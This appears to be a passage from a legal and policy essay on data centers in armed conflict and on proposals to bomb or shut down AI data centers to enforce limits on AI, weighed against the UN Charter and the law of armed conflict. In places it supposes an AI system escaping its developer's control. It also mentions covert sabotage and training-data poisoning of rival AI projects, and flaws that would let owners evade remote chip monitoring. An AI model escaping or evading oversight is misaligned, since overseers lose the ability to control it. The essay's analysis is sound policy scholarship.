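The digital emblem is still far from general use. When the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026, its director-general said that no recognized digital emblem yet existed, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). Swissinfo reports that testing will take several more years and that nobody yet knows the cost. The IETF group had planned a final round of comments on its requirements for November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026.

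States would also have to agree on a legal basis. They could amend the annex to Additional Protocol I that defines signals such as the flashing blue light on medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer.

### What companies owe

Articles 57 and 58 bind the parties to a war and give a cloud company no separate duties. Its managers and engineers can still be prosecuted if they take part in war crimes, and national laws may impose further obligations. Under the UN's voluntary principles on business and human rights, companies should also check whether their services contribute to abuses, with extra care in conflict zones. Buzatu notes that a state can't pass its legal responsibility to a contractor.

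Much of what a company must do in practice therefore comes from its contracts, which can restrict how a military customer uses the cloud or specify which buildings may host its work. A provider can enforce these limits only if it discovers a breach. Microsoft restricted Unit 8200's access only after press reports, a decision its president announced on 25 September 2025 (Katsoni 2026, *When Data Retention Kills Civilians*).

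Contracts can also make it harder for a company to withdraw. Hickey and colleagues point out that some US government contracts require essential services to continue during a crisis, which may prevent a company from invoking force majeure. They also advise companies to ask government customers to cover harm caused by their use of a service, but this protection is usually available only in narrow circumstances.

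The same article recommends that companies publicize the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack could cause. If a company had told Iran that a data center supported ten hospitals, Iran could hardly claim that the danger to patients was unforeseeable. But an enemy that wanted to hurt civilians could misuse the information. A company would also mislead people if it advertised a building as civilian while an army was using it.

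A foreign company may have a claim against a host government that fails to protect the company's data center. Many investment treaties promise "full protection and security", which requires a state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but not with the UAE. Such a claim could be hard to win, because a government under attack can point to the limits of its air defenses and may be able to invoke a national security exception.

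### Proposals for disclosure and new norms

SMEX goes further than current law by arguing that data centers should not be lawful targets. It also accepts that governments and companies must take precautions to keep the sites from becoming targets, and it calls for transparency and a clear separation between military and civilian uses.

The protection of cultural sites is a possible model for a narrower rule. Under a 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention on cultural property, a state can ask an international committee to put a site under enhanced protection, but it must declare that it will not use the site for military purposes. In 2023 the committee gave provisional enhanced protection to 20 sites in Ukraine. A similar register could list data centers that support hospitals or water systems.

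Compliance would be harder to check at a data center than at a cathedral, where visitors would probably notice soldiers. Regular audits of customer records might deter cheating, though companies and governments would resist giving foreign inspectors that access. Russia has not joined the 1999 protocol, so even a well-designed register might not bind the states most likely to attack.

Listing only civilian sites could also reveal military ones by elimination. If a country had twenty large data centers and registered seventeen, an enemy would look closely at the other three. A government could leave some civilian sites off the list to hide the military ones, but the users of those sites would then lose the benefit of registration.

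Less formal agreements may be easier to reach. Since 2015 UN members have endorsed voluntary norms against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public, but these norms don't cover drone strikes. UNIDIR suggests using the UN's new forum on digital security to discuss infrastructure that militaries and civilians share. It is also developing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

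Buzatu proposes a process modeled on the Montreux Document, a 2008 text in which states reaffirmed their existing duties concerning private military companies and listed good practices. A similar text could clarify who must separate workloads, keep records and check AI-generated targeting advice. Because it would create no new obligations, it would be quicker to negotiate than a treaty, but a government could also ignore it.

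## Using force against data centers to enforce limits on AI

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers as part of wider wars. Some writers on AI policy have proposed using force to stop governments or companies from building AI systems that these writers consider too dangerous. Such a strike could start a war, and it could hit a site with no military customers.

### The proposals

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a March 2023 article in TIME magazine. He expected superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and lower the limit on training as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other states should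 "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He listed no sanctions or other steps to try before an airstrike.

Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, and that diplomats should treat human extinction by AI as a worse danger than a full nuclear war. He did not propose nuclear strikes, though some readers thought he had.

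*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, former head of Google; and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that no great power would let a rival build such a system alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Any state that tries should therefore expect sabotage. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

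The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run, and then open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Physical attacks on data centers come next, though the paper calls them "likely unnecessary". The final step is broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. The paper presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) mainly as a description of how states will behave anyway, but it also suggests that states prepare more cyberattacks against AI projects.

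MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed about procedure. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a hundredth of the number used in a recent leading run. Article XII lets a member state take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military action to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, force is a last resort, and trade or financial sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the treaty's executive council reviews each action afterward.

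A related idea reached the Washington policy debate in August 2026. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, then discussed options ranging from diplomacy to strikes on Chinese data centers, and conceded that strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is accurate if "consider" is taken literally, since Stokes wanted officials to study the option and the intelligence they would need.

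### What the UN Charter allows

The Charter permits force in two cases: when the Security Council authorizes it, and in self-defense against an armed attack.

The UN Security Council has wide freedom to decide what threatens international peace. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, and it could say the same of a dangerous training run. But authorizing force requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members and could each veto a strike on their own territory or a partner's. Authorization is realistic only against a state that no permanent member wants to protect, and few such states could afford a leading AI project.

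A state can use force in self-defense without the UN Security Council's permission, but only against an armed attack. Many states and lawyers accept that it may act just before the attack lands. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state in the early 1840s, who required a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others would let a state act at its last real chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. Both tests require that someone is preparing an attack.

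MIRI's draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns self-defense against armed attack, but applies the idea of imminence to research and training. Under the draft, a member may act when another state "imminently intends to conduct activities" aimed at superintelligence. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the finished model might never take part in one. The draft treats the result as a threat to everyone's life, which may be true, but the Charter doesn't make every grave threat a ground for force.

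Self-defense is hardest to invoke against the danger that worries MIRI most, a developer losing control of its system. A company that causes a disaster by accident has not launched an attack, and neither has its government. The attacking state might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility rule out that excuse for breaches of the most fundamental norms, including the ban on aggression.

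Consent is a better legal basis for using force. States that joined MIRI's treaty would agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether such consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a state that never joined it, so the clause is legally weakest against the non-member states that both MIRI and Yudkowsky have in mind.

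The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder are easier to justify legally. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that most cyber operations against a rival's AI, including many that poison its training data, would probably not amount to a use of force. Other rules still restrict them, such as the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. A cyberattack that wrecked a cooling plant and burned out thousands of chips would be legally much closer to a bombing.

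### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

States have already argued over whether a state may bomb a facility to prevent a future danger. On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running, and claimed self-defense against a future Iraqi nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

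On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, along with military bases, commanders and leading scientists. Israel called this the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Nine days later the United States bombed three of the sites and told the UN Security Council that it was defending Israel. The day before Israel's first strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iran in breach of its duties to inspectors. But American intelligence had reported early in 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon and was at least a year from fitting one to a missile.

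At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Iraq and Sierra Leone doubted or denied their legality. The broader reaction to Israel's attack was mostly calls for restraint. Outlook India's *Global Reactions To Israel’s Strikes on Iran* describes warnings and ceasefire demands from China, European powers and a group of 21 Muslim states. Some governments also criticized Iran's nuclear program.

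Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) concludes that the strikes met neither of the Charter's exceptions, because Iran was not carrying out an armed attack or about to begin one. A petition by international law scholars on Völkerrechtsblog takes the same view and rejects "preventive self-defense" as a legal ground. Some experts respond that Israel didn't need a new attack to justify the strikes, because it had been in an armed conflict with Iran since the two exchanged fire in 2024. Even on that view, the strikes had to be necessary and proportionate. The argument would not apply to a state that bombed an AI lab in a country it was at peace with.

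The UN Security Council did not issue a condemnation in 2025 as it had in 1981, but the United States could have vetoed one, so its absence is poor evidence that the law has changed. Repeated attacks may matter more, because a rule that powerful states often break may restrain them less, even if most governments still say it binds them. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel called its strike "preemptive", and Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* asked whether this was a tipping point for the UN Charter.

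A strike on an AI lab would be harder to justify than either of these cases. Iran had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and inspectors had reported its breaches, but no treaty in force bans large training runs. The effects of highly enriched uranium in a bomb are also well understood, whereas experts disagree about what the next AI model will be able to do.

### Whether the lab is a lawful target

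Even if the Council authorized a strike, the law of armed conflict would apply, as Just Security notes, so the data center would have to be a military objective.

A commercial lab that trains a model for the public may contribute nothing to military action. If the strike starts the war, there may be no enemy operations for the lab to contribute to. The danger of its work doesn't change this, just as a private laboratory that handled a lethal virus carelessly would still be civilian.

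The purpose criterion requires reliable evidence that the lab's work is intended for military use. A contract to deliver the finished model to a cyber command would be such evidence. A government's general policy of sharing civilian technology with its army would be much weaker evidence, because it covers nearly every company in the country. An attacker could argue that the lab's future purpose is military because armed forces will want any very capable model. That prediction is fair, but it applies to most useful technology, and treating it as sufficient would make truck factories and steelworks targets in peacetime.

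Another reply is that the model could be used as a weapon. Sites that develop weapons are ordinary military objectives, and a list the ICRC drew up in 1956 included research centers for weapons and war material. In 1943 the Allies bombed a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. If an army was training a model to design weapons or break into enemy networks, its data center would probably also be a military objective once a conflict had begun. A general model is harder to classify because other people could use it in ways its owners don't intend. It may be able to help design a pathogen, for example, even though its developer trained it to write software and tried to block help with pathogens.

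The hardest question is whether preventing a global catastrophe could itself count as the military advantage the law requires. If an attacker feared that an enemy would use the model against its forces, destroying the model would weaken the enemy militarily, and the ordinary test could be applied. If the attacker feared that the model would escape everyone's control, the strike would protect people, including the enemy's own population, but that benefit would be humanitarian rather than military because the strike would not weaken any army.

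There is also a practical reason to leave the catastrophe out of the proportionality assessment. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths. A commander who counted those deaths would find almost no strike excessive, regardless of who was in the building or which hospitals depended on it. Someone convinced of the danger may think that is the right answer, but the estimate would rest on opinion. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They were judging AI in general, not a particular training run in a particular building, so their answers can't establish the "concrete and direct" advantage that the law requires.

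| What happens at the site | Self-defense against its state | Status of the site in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs attacks on the state that wants to strike | Available if necessary and proportionate | Military objective |
| An army trains a weapons-design model, with no attack planned | Not on the prevailing view | Probably a military objective |
| A company trains a general model that could give its country dominance | Not available | Civilian without evidence of military use |
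| A company trains a model it may lose control of | Not available, since nobody is attacking | Civilian |

The proposals for force mostly concern the last two rows of the table. A government could openly break the law and defend doing so on moral grounds. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without UN Security Council authorization, an independent commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The commission could point to violence against civilians that had already happened, whereas a state that bombed a lab would be asking others to trust its forecast of harm.

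Under MIRI's draft, states must limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because an attacker must give up the mission if the expected civilian harm is excessive. MIRI could fix this by adding a sentence keeping the existing rules in force. The added sentence would protect people near the target, but would also rule out the strikes on purely civilian labs that the clause now seems to allow.

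### How much time a strike would gain

A strike that destroyed a project's only data center could stop its training until the project rebuilt or found other chips. But large developers have several sites. If a training run is spread over n equal sites and an attack destroys k of them, the remaining training takes n ÷ (n − k) times as long, assuming that engineers can reorganize the work and have a saved copy of it.

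With five sites, losing one lengthens the rest of the training run by 25 percent, so four months of remaining work would take five. Losing two lengthens it by 67 percent, and losing four makes it five times as long. An attacker would have to find and hit nearly every site to delay the run by more than a few months, unless the run had much longer left.

Better methods then make up for lost chips. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs a sixth as many calculations to reach the same capability a year later. The time needed to offset a loss is then:

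years to offset = ln(computing before ÷ computing after) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If a strike halves a project's computing, sixfold annual gains would make up for the loss in ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. The table also shows the result for threefold gains, an older estimate that MIRI's draft uses.

| Computing destroyed | Offset at sixfold gains | Offset at threefold gains |
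|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 25 months |

At sixfold gains, a delay of one year would require destroying five-sixths of the project's computing.

These figures may be too low, because researchers also use chips to test new methods. If losing half its chips cut a project's yearly gain from sixfold to about 2.4-fold (half the exponential growth rate), making up for the loss would take 9.3 months instead of 4.6. But a developer could shorten the delay by copying methods that others had published.

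In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still ranked computing at or near the top of the resources AI research needs, so a strike could also slow the search for better methods. Other developers may use more computing for a leading model, and according to MIRI's draft, public data allows confident estimates for only some models.

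A run of that size doesn't need a giant campus. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 calculations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would finish 10^26 calculations in about a month, and 10,000 would need nine and a half months. Researchers can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000, so a state that bombed every large campus it knew of might slow a determined rival without stopping it. Besides those 10,000 chips, the rival would need the right methods and people, and chips for the experiments that come before the final run.

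An attacker who wants to prevent an AI model from existing has to strike before its training ends, when nobody can yet test what the finished model will do. The evidence of danger is best after training, but by then the developer can keep copies of the weights in several countries, and destroying the data center removes only one place to run the model.

### Hiding, retaliation and deterrence

A strike can also lead a state to continue the work in secret. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the 1981 raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. After Israel's first strikes in June 2025, Iran broke the IAEA's seals and moved containers from its nuclear sites, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with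 the agency, and Opinio Juris reported that inspectors had lost access by September. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated", while other assessments found that Iran could recover within months. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months after the first American strikes.

AI work would be easier to move than a uranium plant. A developer could rent chips in another country, or divide its own chips among ordinary-looking buildings and accept slower training. It would also have good reason to stop publishing details that now help outsiders track it.

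Supporters of force can answer that a sufficiently credible threat would deter anyone from building a forbidden cluster, so no attack would be needed to delay it. For deterrence to work, each government must know what would trigger an attack. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct, observable event, which would leave both sides unsure whether a rival had crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and want states to agree on the steps of escalation and open their sites to inspection, so that nobody bombs a data center that only answers customers' requests.

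They also want data centers to stay vulnerable, and they recommend formal understandings against burying them. They argue that burying one would take three to five times as long as a normal build and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that even a rumor of it could alarm rivals. But the wars of 2026 have given owners a reason to protect their data centers better. In response to drones, the UAE is reportedly considering underground halls and Yandex is spreading its cloud over more sites. A rival may not be able to tell whether a buried hall protects bank records or a bid for superintelligence. Their advice to build large AI sites far from cities, however, fits well with the duty to keep likely targets away from civilians.

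The threat could also fail by provoking a war. Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's Global Times, wrote in response to the CNAS proposal that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases, data centers and targets in the United States itself. 蕃新聞 reports that he described this as a way to deter an attack. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but American planners could not assume that Beijing would do less. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to risk a war between nuclear powers over what a data center might be doing.

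*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. It would make the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain little from attacking. That could reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would not address the concerns of people who think the AI itself is the danger, since the race would continue.

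### Shutting a data center down without destroying it

Governments can stop a training run without explosives if they have access to the site. A utility can cut the power, technicians can remove the chips, or the operator can switch the machines off while inspectors make sure they stay off.

| Method | How soon training could restart | Effect on civilian services |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Within hours or days of reconnection | The whole building fails once backup power runs out |
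| Remove the chips | After months, if replacements are scarce | Other servers can keep running |
| Switch off under supervision | Within days if inspectors are expelled | Operators can move services out first |
| Slow the links between chips | Within days if someone restores the links | AI services can continue |

Cutting the power is the quickest method, but it works badly at a site with its own power plant. An outage is also as indiscriminate as a fire while it lasts. Hospitals would lose the same systems, though they could recover their data afterward. A foreign state that cut the power by bombing a substation would still be using force, possibly against a whole town.

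Removing the chips has a longer-lasting effect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers, at the usual eight chips per server. A crew removing 500 servers a day would need 25 days, and guards would have to control the building throughout. The chips could be kept in sealed storage and returned to their owner if the dispute ended, which would avoid destroying billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the executive council could order a member to hand over AI hardware after a violation.

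Supervised shutdown is the mildest way to stop all the work. Under the draft, chips must be off whenever inspectors can't be confident that nobody is using them for prohibited training, and inspectors or other approved methods must keep verifying that they are off. Models for this supervision include the IAEA, which watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. MIRI acknowledges that if the chips stay in place, a government that threw out the inspectors could resume training almost at once. But expelling them would publicly warn other states, which would not have to infer a violation from satellite pictures.

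Enforcing limits may not require turning everything off. Training usually needs much faster links between chips than answering requests does, so the draft also allows limits on those links. A data hall could then keep running a hospital's AI assistant but could no longer train a large model. Since 2023, developers have tested training methods that need less communication between chips, which weakens this safeguard. This is one reason the draft would restrict research on distributed training.

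With remote off-switches, inspectors might not need to travel to data centers. The draft mentions chips that its council could disable remotely, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches that several states would control. MIRI's researchers think current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners get around remote monitoring, so they would rely on people at the site until it improves. A hacker who found a flaw in an off-switch might also shut down services that patients depend on.

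All of these methods need the host state's cooperation or physical control of the building. If a government asked for help against a company on its territory, foreign inspectors could take part without any war, and no one would have to ask whether the data center was a military objective. If the government refused to cooperate, sending soldiers to seize the chips would violate the same UN Charter rule as bombing the building, though it might do far less damage to civilian services.

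Iraq is an example of force and inspections used together. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. UN and IAEA inspectors spent years finding and dismantling equipment, including some that the wartime bombing had missed. Iraq accepted the inspectors only after losing the war and under heavy sanctions, and it repeatedly obstructed them. When cooperation broke down in December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years.
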